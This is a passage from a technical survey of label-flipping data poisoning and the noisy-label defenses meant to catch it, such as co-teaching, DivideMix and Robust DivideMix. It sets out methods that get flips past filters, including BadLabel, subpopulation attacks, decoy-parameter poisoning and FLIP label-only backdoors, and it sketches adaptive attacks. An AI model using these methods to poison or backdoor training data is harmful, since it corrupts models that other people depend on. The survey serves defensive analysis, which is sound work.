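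These results were strong in 2018, but later methods have done better, including confident learning in tests by Northcutt and colleagues. Wei, Feng and colleagues proposed a successor called JoCoR in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement* (2020). It trains both networks with a single loss that also penalizes disagreement, and uses that loss to select examples for both. With 80% of MNIST labels flipped evenly, JoCoR reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for co-teaching and 23.4% for ordinary training. JoCoR assumes that two networks are unlikely to agree on a wrong label. This is plausible for scattered errors, but much less so when an attacker has given similar examples the same wrong label, because both networks train on the same data.

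Han and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows the noise rate, and set τ equal to it. They varied τ on MNIST to see how much this mattered:

| τ as a multiple of the true noise rate | 20%, spread evenly | 50%, spread evenly | 45%, all to one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.9% | 75.9% | 66.7% |
| 0.75 | 96.3% | 82.0% | 77.9% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 91.3% | 87.6% |
| 1.25 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 97.9% |
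| 1.5 | 99.4% | 79.4% | 69.5% |

Dropping somewhat more than the true share helped in every column, probably because a network can learn handwritten digits from far fewer than 60,000 examples. Dropping 1.5 times the true share hurt at the higher noise rates, where it left only a quarter to a third of the data. A defender who doesn't know how many labels an attacker has flipped therefore has to guess this important setting. Han and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate from a validation set, which again requires trusted labels.

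### When a low loss means a correct label

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) gives conditions under which correct labels have lower losses than wrong ones. The paper assumes class-conditional noise, in which an example of true class *i* has the label *j* with probability $T_{ij}$. The network with the lowest expected loss on such labels predicts these probabilities. Its loss on an example labeled *j* is therefore $-\log T_{jj}$ if the label is correct and $-\log T_{ij}$ if the true class is *i*.

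The correct label has the lower loss whenever $T_{jj}$ is larger than $T_{ij}$, which holds if each label is more common in its own class than in any other. Gui and colleagues also require the correct label to be the most common one within each class, so that the network predicts the right class. Northcutt and colleagues needed the same two conditions for confident learning.

The theorem compares only examples with the same label. Suppose that 45% of dogs keep their label and the rest are split evenly between "wolf" and "fox", while 52% of cats keep theirs and the other 48% are labeled "lynx". If most wolves, foxes and lynxes are labeled correctly, both conditions hold. The ideal network's loss is 0.80 on a correctly labeled dog but only 0.73 on a cat labeled "lynx". Co-teaching ranks the whole batch together, so it would drop the correctly labeled dog before the mislabeled cat.

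Real networks only approximate the ideal one. A second theorem allows for this, provided that the error in every predicted probability stays below

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(T_{jj} - T_{ij}\right).$$

The limit is 0.22 when half of the labels are flipped evenly across ten classes. It is only 0.05 when 45% are flipped to one class, although fewer labels are wrong. This is consistent with MentorNet's low accuracy in the second case.

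Gui and colleagues confirmed that mislabeled examples could have lower losses than correctly labeled ones once half or more of a class had the same wrong label. They also found that an example's loss fluctuates from epoch to epoch. Their method ranks the examples within each label by their average loss over many epochs.

They measured how many of the kept labels were correct when each method dropped exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels. Recall (the share of wrong labels dropped) then equals precision (the share of dropped labels that were wrong), and both can be calculated from their figures. With 10% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped to one class, co-teaching dropped 82% of the wrong labels and 2% of the correct ones. With 40% flipped, it dropped 72% of the wrong labels and 19% of the correct ones. Ranking by label and by average loss raised recall to 89% with 10% flipped and 77%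 with 40% flipped.

All of this concerns label errors that depend only on the true class. An attacker's errors usually depend on the individual input, and Gui and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Dropping more than the attacker flipped

When only a few labels are wrong, co-teaching can drop mostly correctly labeled examples, a problem obscured by the high noise rates in these experiments. If an attacker flips 3% of the labels, a batch of 128 examples contains about four flips on average. With a τ of 0.2, each network drops about 26 examples from the batch once the keep rate has reached its final value. Even if the network drops all four flips, the other 22 dropped examples are correctly labeled, so precision can't exceed about 15% on average.

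In a training set of 50,000, this means dropping 10,000 examples per epoch to catch at most 1,500 flips. The other 8,500 or more are correctly labeled, and they tend to be the hard examples, whose losses stay high the longest.

Setting τ to 0.03 would avoid most of this waste, but then each network would drop only four examples per batch. Random shuffling puts five or more flips in about a third of the batches, so even a network that gave every flip a higher loss than every correct label would train on roughly 18% of the flips in each epoch. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) criticizes selection within batches for assuming that every batch has the same share of wrong labels. Ranking the whole training set before each epoch is more accurate but requires at least one extra pass over the set. As a compromise, the paper sets one threshold per epoch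 for the whole data set and applies it batch by batch.

*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* tries to recover some of the hard examples by tracking how the network's confidence in a label changes during training, because confidence in a correct label may keep rising while the loss is still high. Adding this method to existing selection methods, including co-teaching, generally kept many more of the correct labels without letting in a larger share of wrong ones. An attacker's flips could also pass this test if the network was steadily learning them.

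The cleanest selection of examples can train a less accurate network than a more contaminated one. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) flipped 25% of CIFAR-10's labels, using a substitute model to choose the flips, and trained on a quarter of the data. Keeping the examples most likely to be clean according to their loss gave the lowest contamination score on the paper's measure, 0.0005, but an accuracy of only 77.4%. A rival rule had a contamination score of 0.072 and reached 81.9% accuracy. The examples with the lowest losses were probably too similar to one another to teach the network much.

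### DivideMix

DivideMix, which Li, Socher and Hoi introduced in 2020, keeps the images that co-teaching would drop and discards only their labels. *SelectMix* (2025) describes it as building on co-teaching's idea of an early gap between clean and noisy labels. It works roughly like this:

1. Train two networks on all the data for a short time.
2. Calculate the loss of every training example and fit two bell curves to the results, one for low losses and one for high losses.
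3. Estimate the probability that each example belongs to the low-loss curve. Keep its label if the probability is above a threshold, and otherwise treat the image as unlabeled.
4. Train on both groups with MixMatch, a method that uses the network's own predictions as labels for unlabeled images and trains on blends of different examples.
5. Divide the data again before the next epoch, with each network using the division made by the other.

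If the low-loss curve is $N_1$ and accounts for a share $\pi_1$ of the data, and the high-loss curve is $N_2$ with a share $\pi_2$, the probability in step 3 is

$$P(\text{clean} \mid \ell) = \frac{\pi_1 N_1(\ell)}{\pi_1 N_1(\ell) + \pi_2 N_2(\ell)}.$$

The method estimates the two shares from the losses, so the defender doesn't need to know the flip rate. It also compares examples across the whole training set instead of within a batch. But if the attacker flipped only a few percent of the labels, the high-loss curve may describe hard examples better than flipped ones.

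The unlabeled images improve accuracy substantially. In the experiment with 25% of labels flipped, full DivideMix reached 84.8%, over seven points more than training on the quarter of the data with the lowest losses. It also took 4.8 times as long as the rival rule. But the flips in this experiment tended to have high losses, which suited DivideMix. The paper includes no test against an attacker who knew which models the defender would use to score examples.

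### Flips that the network learns first

*BadLabel* (2023) describes an attack that removes the difference in loss on which all these defenses rely. The attacker needs the training images and their correct labels, and trains an ordinary network to plan the flips:

1. Set up an affinity array, a table with a row for each training example and a column for each class. Each entry records how well that class suits that example.
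2. While the network trains, repeatedly update each row using the gradient of the loss with respect to the label.
3. Use the finished table to choose which examples to flip and which wrong label to give each one, up to the chosen flip rate.

Step 2 uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_c y_c \log p_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the rest. The gradient with respect to $y_c$ is $-\log p_c$, so a class with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.7 and a class with a probability of 0.001 gets 6.9. The gradient therefore shows which change of label would raise the loss most. Repeating the update during training prevents a single odd prediction from deciding the flip.

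Labels chosen for their high loss probably end up with a low one because the attack's choices are so consistent. A network makes its most extreme predictions on clear, typical images, so these are the most damaging to flip. Similar images also tend to have the same least plausible class. If that class is "frog" for most trucks, the attack produces a large group of clear truck photographs labeled "frog". Each of those labels would have a very high loss under the network used to choose the flips, but a new network trained on all of them can easily learn to label trucks "frog". The remaining correct labels belong to less typical trucks, which take longer to learn. The third row of the earlier table shows this pattern, with 60 out of 100 dogs labeled "cat".

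Paudice and colleagues expected flips far from the class boundary to stand out. BadLabel suggests that this is true only while they are rare.

These are the best test accuracies that three methods reached on CIFAR-10 under the attack:

| Method | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.8% | 58.8% | 39.6% |
| Co-teaching | 80.4% | 56.8% | 14.4% |
| DivideMix | 84.8% | 58.4% | 28.4% |

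Co-teaching and DivideMix both helped at 20%. At 40%, co-teaching did two points worse than no defense, and DivideMix made almost no difference. At 60%, both did much worse than ordinary training, and co-teaching was close to the 10% accuracy of random guessing.

Some arithmetic shows how small-loss selection can be worse than nothing. Suppose that the defender drops a share of examples equal to the flip rate, and compare a perfect ranking of the losses with one that is completely reversed:

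| Labels flipped | Examples kept | Wrong labels among those kept, perfect ranking | Wrong labels among those kept, reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 25% |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 67% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

A reversed ranking does little harm at 20%, because most of the kept labels are still correct, but at 60% it would leave the network no correct labels to train on. BadLabel doesn't reverse the ranking completely, at least at 20%, where co-teaching still gained 3.6 points. But the results at 60% suggest that co-teaching was dropping mostly correct labels.

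The attack didn't defeat ProMix, a later method that also accepts labels matching the network's confident predictions. ProMix reached 95.0% with 20% of labels flipped. Developers choosing a defense from this family have good reason to prefer a newer one to co-teaching.

### Similar failures without an attacker

Wrong labels that are easy to learn can also arise by accident. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, degraded CIFAR-10 images in various ways and asked a pool of four trained classifiers to label them. For each image, they used the prediction of one classifier chosen at random. They then trained new networks on the original, undamaged images with these labels and compared the results with an older benchmark, in which weaker classifiers label undamaged images:

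| How the wrong labels arose | Labels wrong | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker classifiers, clear images | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Low-contrast images | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Images with random speckle | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Coarsely pixelated images | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |

At nearly the same noise rate, co-teaching gained 2.5 points in the first row and lost more than 16 in the second because the errors were distributed differently. The classifiers often labeled speckled images "frog", which raised that label's share by 22 percentage points. Only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. This many wrong labels in one class violates the condition that Gui and colleagues identified, because images from some other classes may be labeled "frog" more often than they are labeled correctly.

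Islam and colleagues attribute the failures to the wrong labels fitting the damaged images. This can't be the whole explanation, because co-teaching also failed when it trained on the undamaged originals. Using the damaged images reduced co-teaching's accuracy from 42.8% to 22.1% for low contrast, but made almost no difference for speckle.

In these tests, DivideMix scored 69% to 72% with only about 10% of labels wrong, while ordinary training scored about 85%. DivideMix usually performs so much better than this that the training setup may not have suited it. The co-teaching results are more convincing, because co-teaching beat ordinary training in every setting with less than 22% noise.

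These experiments had no attacker, and the errors were ordinary classifier mistakes. A defender who sees co-teaching fail therefore can't conclude that someone tampered with the labels.

### Perturbing the labels

*BadLabel* also proposes a defense, Robust DivideMix. At each epoch, this defense changes the labels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the resulting losses to separate clean examples from flipped ones. It keeps the labels of a small set of examples that look clean and, like DivideMix, trains on the others without their labels.

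Perturbing a label can separate two groups whose ordinary losses overlap because it also reveals how extreme the network's prediction is. Take one step of size *s* along the gradient, so that the number for each class in the label increases by $-s \log p_c$. The loss becomes

$$-\log p_y + s\sum_c (\log p_c)^2,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the original label. The sum is largest when the network is nearly certain, because a prediction close to 1 for one class leaves tiny probabilities for the others. Here are three made-up examples with ten classes, where all the classes other than the network's favorite share the remaining probability equally:

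| Example | Probability of its label | Ordinary loss | Loss with *s* = 0.001 | Loss with *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label, learned early | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 4.17 |
| Correct label, partly learned | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| Random flip, not yet learned | 0.01 | 4.50 | 4.68 | 6.32 |

The flip that the network learned early has a lower ordinary loss than the correct label, so it looks cleaner. A large enough perturbation reverses their order, and the random flip still has the highest loss of the three. A step of 0.001 is too small to reverse the order.

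On BadLabel's flips, Robust DivideMix reached 92.1% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped, 86.7% with 40% and 76.5% with 60%. DivideMix scored 7, 28 and 48 points lower. The result at 60% is notable because most of the labels were wrong and the method had no trusted set.

It can do this only by making an assumption about which labels are wrong. Under the perturbed loss, a label is suspect if the network is extremely confident in it early in training, but a network can be just as confident in a correct label on an easy image. In the example above, a correct label with a probability of 0.99 would have the same score as the flipped one. The method works when the attacker has flipped the labels of most easy images, as BadLabel probably does.

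The size of the perturbation matters too, and the experiments varied it with the flip rate. A real defender wouldn't know the flip rate and, without trusted labels, would find it hard to tell which size worked best. ProMix also beat Robust DivideMix by about three points at a 20% flip rate.

### What an adaptive attacker could do

BadLabel computes its flips against ordinary training and uses the same flips against every defense, so an attacker who adapted the flips to co-teaching or DivideMix could do at least as much damage as BadLabel's results show.

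The same is true of Robust DivideMix. No published attack appears to target it, so its high accuracy shows only that it withstands an attack designed before it existed. An attacker who knew about the perturbation could leave the easiest images alone and flip moderately easy ones, aiming for flipped labels that the network learns at the same speed as the correct ones. The flipped and correct labels would then have similar losses before and after the perturbation. An experiment would be needed to find out whether enough damaging flips of this kind exist.

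Such tests may be lacking partly because research on noisy labels and research on attacks have developed separately. Bal and colleagues, for example, distinguish their work on deliberately damaging labels from the literature on learning with noise. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* is an exception because its defense adapts a selection method from the noisy-label literature.

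Co-teaching is also vulnerable to attacks that choose flips during training. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* suggests that an attacker could get the necessary access through compromised labeling software, a job at a data provider or control of some crowd workers. Co-teaching has an advantage over confident learning against these attacks because it checks every batch as it arrives. But an attacker who can see the current model can calculate the loss of each possible flip and choose only those with a loss below the cutoff.

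BadLabel's flip rates are also far higher than most attackers could achieve. Flipping 20% of CIFAR-10's labels means changing 10,000 of them, while the attacker that Dey and Islam studied changes 1,500. If 1,500 flips were spread across all ten classes, the correct labels would greatly outnumber the wrong ones, and the network would probably learn the correct labels first. BadLabel's results provide little evidence about whether co-teaching would fail against so few flips.

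This changes when the attacker concentrates the flips, as in the earlier example of a region of 250 similar examples with 200 flipped labels, which are only 0.4% of a training set of 50,000. A network that treats the examples alike soon gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.8. Its loss is then 0.22 on the flipped labels and 1.61 on the 50 correct ones, so small-loss selection starts to drop the correct labels. After that, the network trains only on flipped labels in that region. As the probability of the wrong class rises to 0.99, the loss on the correct labels rises to 4.6, which makes them even less likely to be selected again. The second network doesn't help, because it learns the same wrong class from the same region.

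## Flips concentrated in one group of examples

The damage an attacker can do with a given flip budget depends on where the flips are. Scattered flips conflict with the correct labels around them, but flips within a group of similar examples are consistent with one another, so they can outnumber the correct labels among an example's neighbors and mask one another's influence scores. Concentrating flips uses no more of the budget than scattering the same number.

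### Poisoned examples placed together

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested coordinated attacks against five filters that remove unusual examples before training. The attacker had more power than a label flipper because it added new examples and chose both their inputs and their labels. It also knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. The defender scored every example with one of the filters, removed the most unusual 5% of each class, and trained a linear support vector machine on the rest.

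| Filter | What it measures | Uses the label? |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from the average example with the same label | Yes |
| Slab | The same distance, but only along the line between the two class averages | Yes |
| Loss | Loss under a model trained on all the data, including the poison | Yes |
| SVD | How far the input lies outside the main directions in which the data vary | No |
| k-NN | Distance to the fifth-nearest example | No |

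Unlike the neighbor vote that Paudice and colleagues used, the k-NN filter measures the distance to an example's neighbors and ignores their labels. An attacker can evade it by putting several poisoned examples in almost the same place, so that each has close neighbors. A tight cluster also helps the attacker evade the SVD filter, because it shifts the main directions toward itself, and the loss filter, because fitting a whole cluster lowers a model's loss more than fitting one stray example.

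Crowding the poison together might seem to weaken the attack, but Koh and colleagues proved that it need not. Their theorem covers two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, and assumes that any input lying between two inputs that pass the filter would also pass. Copies of just two distinct examples, one per class, can then reproduce the effect of any set of poisoned examples. This works because poisoned examples affect the trained parameters only through the sum of their gradients. At the end of training,

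$$\lambda\hat\theta + \sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; x, y) + \sum_{\text{poison}} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; x, y) = 0,$$

where λ sets the penalty on large parameters. In a support vector machine, an example that lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary has the gradient $-yx$, with *y* equal to +1 or −1. Fifty such examples with the same label therefore have the same total gradient as fifty copies of their average.

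The L2 and slab filters are harder to evade this way, because poisoning a few percent of the data barely moves the class averages. The attacker instead searches only among inputs that fall within the filters' cutoffs.

To get past the loss filter, two of the three attacks in the paper use "decoy parameters", which describe a bad model that the attacker wants the defender to end up with:

1. Copy some of the test examples, flip their labels and add them to the clean training data.
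2. Train a model on the result. It should make many errors on the test data while still fitting the clean training data fairly well.
3. Search for poisoned examples that have a low loss under this model and that push the defender's training toward it.

If the attack works, the defender's model ends up close to the decoy, so the poisoned examples have a low loss and the filter keeps them.

With 3% poison, the strongest attack raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, despite the filter that limited it most. The Enron training set had 4,137 emails, so the attacker added about 124 and the defender removed about 210. Removing more emails than the attacker added did not help much, because most of those removed must have been genuine.

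The decoy made a large difference. Without it, the loss filter held a similar attack to a 10% error rate on Enron. The loss filter also greatly reduced the damage when the defender used a loss function the attacker didn't expect, or trained for only one pass through the data. Some data sets were hard to attack. For example, one attack had almost no effect on a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s.

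### What carries over to label flipping

Koh and colleagues also tried a label-only attack, which picked emails from the Enron test set, flipped their labels and added them to the training data. With 3% poison, and when the L2 filter was the only defense, it raised the error rate by 2 percentage points, compared with 15 to 20 for their main attacks. They concluded that controlling only the labels gives an attacker little power. That is reassuring about general damage, but an attack on one group has to move only a small part of the class boundary.

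The choice of filter matters even more against label flips. The SVD and k-NN scores depend only on the input, so flipping an example's label leaves both scores unchanged and only moves the example into the other class's ranking. A defender who relied on either filter would have almost no protection.

Flips alone can also produce wrong labels with a low loss, as BadLabel showed. An attacker who can only flip labels cannot add similar inputs to form a cluster, but most data sets already contain groups of similar examples, and the attacker only has to find one.

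Defenses that look for isolated examples are likely to miss flips concentrated in one group. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) drop training examples whose gradients are unlike those of any other example in their class. They designed this for attacks that slightly alter images, where the poisoned images that do the damage become isolated during training. Similar inputs with the same wrong label should have similar gradients, so they would not be isolated.

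### Choosing a group

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski and colleagues tried two ways of choosing a group. One uses existing annotations, such as age and race in a data set of faces. The other finds groups automatically:

1. Train a network on separate data from the same source, because this attacker can't see the real training set.
2. Use the network to convert each example into features, and compress these to ten numbers.
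3. Sort the examples into 100 clusters and choose one to attack.

The attacker then adds wrongly labeled examples from that cluster to the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy in the five worst-hit clusters by 33 points when it clustered features from the network's last layer, but by only 19 when it clustered raw pixels. Good features therefore help the attacker as well as a defender who compares neighboring examples.

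These are the results for large networks when the attacker added about as many wrongly labeled examples as the group already had. Each row is an average over the five worst-hit groups:

| Data | Training examples | Examples added | Accuracy lost in the group | Accuracy lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (faces, classified by gender) | 7,000 | about 38 | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| IMDB film reviews | 12,500 | about 136 | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |
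| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | about 181 | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |

On CIFAR-10, poison equal to 0.7% of the training set made the network misclassify most of a group. But these were the worst-hit groups, identified after the attack, so an attacker targeting one particular group should expect less damage on average. Groups defined by annotations were also harder to attack. On census records used to predict income, doubling the amount of poison lowered accuracy by 19.5 points for the five worst-hit annotated groups, compared with 36.7 points for clusters. In one annotated group, Black women whose education ended with high school, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

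### Filters against group attacks

Jagielski and colleagues then tested four defenses. TRIM, which is similar to small-loss selection, trains a model, drops the examples with the highest loss, retrains on the rest and repeats. SEVER works similarly but drops examples with unusual gradients. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both designed for backdoors, look for unusual patterns in a network's internal features.

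TRIM and SEVER had the advantage of knowing exactly how many poisoned examples to look for. These are the points of accuracy that four groups of faces lost when the attacker added twice as many examples as the group had:

| Group | No defense | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM repaired the first group completely (the negative number means accuracy ended slightly higher than before the attack) and made the fourth slightly worse. A defender would need correct labels for the group to know which result to expect.

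Activation clustering found every poisoned face in its test, but it removed about 1,800 images, a quarter of the training set, to catch roughly 40. Its precision was about 2%. The group's accuracy loss fell only from 22 points to 19. On film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the training set and caught 13% of the poisoned reviews, slightly worse than removing reviews at random.

A small artificial example shows how TRIM can backfire. The training set had three groups of 20 points, and the attacker added 30 wrongly labeled points to one of them. The model learned the wrong label for that group, so the 20 genuine points had the highest losses in the group. TRIM removed them and kept the wrongly labeled ones, and the model became even less accurate. Jagielski and colleagues didn't test neighbor relabeling, confident learning or influence scores, but all three can make the same mistake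 once wrong labels are the majority in a group.

### Flipping labels already in the training set

An attacker can win that majority with fewer changes by flipping existing labels than by adding mislabeled examples. If a group has 100 correctly labeled examples, the attacker needs either 51 flips or 101 additions, because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, studied this kind of attack in 1,626 training runs. They defined groups by annotations and usually flipped either half or two-thirds of a group's labels. With two-thirds flipped, the largest model trained on census data lost up to 80 points of accuracy on a group that made up 3% of the training set, although the attack changed only 2% of all labels. For groups of similar relative size, the loss was around 35 points in classifying internet comments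 as toxic or not, and around 25 points in classifying photographs of celebrities by gender. They suggest that the census models were easier to attack because the features that defined each group were columns in the data, while an image model has to infer hair color or age from pixels.

Larger models were usually more vulnerable. Flipping two-thirds of the labels in one group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists lowered accuracy by 2 points for a very small language model and by 82 points for a medium-sized one. An experiment with artificial data suggests why. A larger network could bend its boundary around the attacked group alone, but a simple linear classifier hardly changed its boundary there because correctly labeled groups nearby held it in place.

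The smallest groups of comments and photographs lost only 4 and 9 points on average. The models apparently didn't learn to distinguish these groups from the rest of the data. This sets a practical minimum group size for the attack, at least for groups defined by human annotation. Clusters taken from a network's own features might behave differently, since the network already separates them. Gupta and colleagues did not test any defenses.

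### Why overall accuracy hides the attack

When the attacked group is an entire class, simple arithmetic limits how much overall accuracy can fall. Let $s_c$ be the share of test examples in class *c* and $a_c$ the model's accuracy on that class. Overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_c s_c a_c.$$

If an attack changes the model's accuracy on trucks and on no other class, then

$$A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}} = s_{\text{truck}}\,(a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}) \le s_{\text{truck}},$$

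where the two lowercase terms are the accuracy on trucks before and after the attack. Their difference can't exceed 1, so overall accuracy can fall by no more than the class's share of the data.

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) uses this bound to explain an attack on a network that identifies vehicles by their sound. The data set had about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks made up 2.7%. Dahme relabeled 48 randomly chosen truck recordings as "car", which is 0.5% of the data set but about 26% of the trucks used for training. Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both with and without the attack.

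Dahme presents the bound as valid for any attack, but it holds only if accuracy on the other classes stays the same. If the flips also made the network mistake buses for cars, overall accuracy could fall further.

The experiment is less convincing than the bound. If the network had classified nearly all trucks correctly before the attack, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Accuracy didn't fall, so either the network already misclassified many trucks or it improved on other vehicles by the same amount. A network that classified every recording as a car would score 84.4%, about three points below the one in the study. Dahme also lists a test with 192 flipped truck labels, although the training set had only about 182 trucks.

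Flipping a quarter of a rare class could still plausibly do serious damage. Cars outnumber trucks by about 30 to 1, so a truck that sounds somewhat like a car may have mostly cars as neighbors even before the attack. A neighbor vote would then leave the flipped labels in place and might overwrite the correct ones too. Dahme did not test any label-cleaning method.

Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose this attack if the test labels were correct. It would be less useful against an attack on a group within a class, such as small dogs, because most developers don't measure accuracy for groups that nobody has defined.

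### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose that a training set contains 100 nearly identical photographs, with 60 labeled "dog" and 40 labeled "cat". The defender knows that all 100 show the same kind of animal. There are two possible explanations:

- The animals are cats, and an attacker flipped 60 labels to "dog".
- The animals are dogs, and an attacker flipped 40 labels to "cat".

The training set is the same in both cases. A filter that sees only the data must therefore do the same thing in both, whatever method it uses:

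| What the filter does | Wrong labels left if they are cats | Wrong labels left if they are dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Relabels all as "dog" | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Relabels all as "cat" | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Removes those labeled "cat" | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Removes everything | None left | None left |

No relabeling rule can do well in both cases. A rule that labels *d* of the 100 photographs "dog" makes *d* errors if they are all cats and 100 − *d* errors if they are all dogs. These add up to 100, so the rule makes at least 50 errors in one of the two cases. Removing all the photographs leaves no wrong labels, but the model then has no examples of these animals to learn from.

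When errors are random, a defender has very good reason to think that 40 flips are more likely than 60. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the observed labels are $(0.9/0.1)^{20}$, or about 10¹⁹, times more probable if the animals are dogs. This reasoning fails against an attacker who can flip 60 labels and knows that the defender trusts the majority, because the attacker would flip 60 to exploit that trust.

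A third explanation is possible if the defender doesn't know that the animals are all of one kind. The group might contain 60 dogs and 40 cats that look alike in small photographs, all correctly labeled. A filter that removed the minority would then discard 40 hard examples.

Jagielski and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that some models cannot be defended. They assume two classes, data that fall into *k* separate groups, and a model that predicts the majority label within each group. The smallest group has at most *n*/*k* of the *n* training examples, so adding about that many wrongly labeled examples is enough to change the model's decision for that group. With 10,000 examples in 100 groups, this is at most about 1% of the data.

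Real models don't fully meet these assumptions. No group in the experiments fell to 0% accuracy, even with twice as much poison as genuine data. A model can also learn about one group from others that resemble it, as the linear classifier did in the test by Gupta and colleagues. But this assumes that similar groups share a class, which leads to mistakes when a rare group belongs to a different class from its neighbors.

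### What breaks the tie

One trustworthy label is enough to determine the correct label for all 100 photographs, if the defender knows that they show the same kind of animal. To get trustworthy labels for every group, a defender could sort the training inputs into 100 clusters, as the attacker does, and have someone check five random labels in each. If the attacker has flipped two-thirds of the labels in a cluster, the chance that none of the five is flipped is $(1/3)^5$, or 0.4%. If the attacker has flipped only a quarter, the chance rises to 24%. The checks would also be less effective if the defender's clusters split up the attacked group and mixed each part with correctly labeled examples.

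Information from outside the training set, such as who supplied each label or when, can also help if the defender has it. Koh and colleagues describe earlier work that used each example's arrival time, on the theory that an attack will affect only a few short periods. If the 60 "dog" labels all came from one new account on the same afternoon, they deserve more suspicion than 40 "cat" labels collected over a year.

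Dahme proposes storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the labels and checking it before training. Changing even one label would change the fingerprint, so the defender would know that someone had tampered with the data. The check works however the flips are arranged, which makes it a good defense against an attacker who gains access to a finished data set. It can't detect wrong labels that an annotator submitted before the fingerprint was made.

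A limit on the number of flips can also rule out an explanation. If no attacker could change more than 50 labels, the 60 "dog" labels can't all be flips, so the animals must be dogs. More generally, in a group of identical examples that all belong to one class, the majority label must be correct if the group is more than twice as large as the flip budget. This protects only large groups. An attacker who can flip 1% of 50,000 labels has 500 flips, so a group would need more than 1,000 examples to be safe.

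Certified defenses guarantee that a prediction will stay the same, but only up to a fixed number of flips. One type divides the training set into parts without looking at the labels, trains a model on each part and takes a vote, so ten flips can't overturn a lead of more than 20 votes. Yang and colleagues note that defenses using ensembles of models often reduce accuracy.

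## A 2026 comparison of label audits on a label-only backdoor

An attack on one group of examples causes errors on ordinary inputs, so a developer who measures accuracy within the right group can find it. A backdoor causes errors only on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger, which ordinary test data don't include. Unlike someone who wants to cause general damage, the attacker needs the model to stay accurate on everything else so that the developer doesn't become suspicious.

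Random label flips can't easily plant a backdoor and preserve accuracy on ordinary images. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh wanted a network to classify trucks as deer whenever a faint wave pattern lay over the image. Relabeling 1,500 random CIFAR-10 training trucks as deer worked on 23.0% of test trucks with the pattern. Relabeling all 5,000 worked on 94.9%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 83.0%, about as much as if the model got every truck wrong. Their method, FLIP, worked on 99.8% with 1,500 flips, or 3% of the training set, and kept ordinary accuracy at 89.9%.

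### How FLIP chooses the flips

FLIP tries to reproduce the effect of a conventional backdoor without altering any image that the developer will train on:

1. Make a private copy of the training set and add trucks that contain the trigger, labeled "deer". Train "expert" networks on this copy and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Return to the clean images and give each one an adjustable label that can spread its weight over several classes. From a checkpoint $\theta_k$, take one training step on a batch that includes triggered trucks, and call the result $\theta_{k+1}$. From the same checkpoint, take a step on the same batch with the triggers removed and the adjustable labels in place, and call the result $\phi_{k+1}$. Adjust the labels to reduce the gap between the two results, then repeat with other checkpoints.
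3. For each image, compare the strongest wrong class in its adjustable label with the correct class. Flip the images where the wrong class leads by the most, and give each one that wrong class as its new label.

The gap in step 2 is

$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}.$$

It is 0 if both steps end at the same point, and 1 if the step on the relabeled images goes nowhere.

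This procedure does not restrict the flips to trucks or to the label "deer". Dey and Islam counted 1,297 trucks among the 1,500 flipped images, and 1,209 images that were relabeled "deer". In an attack that made the network classify dogs as cats, 1,416 of the flipped images were dogs and 1,499 were relabeled "cat".

The attack's success rises steeply with the number of flips. In the original experiments, 150 flips made the attack work on 12.4% of triggered trucks, 300 on 54.9%, 500 on 87.2% and 1,000 on 99.4%. A defender therefore has to remove most of the flips before the backdoor weakens much.

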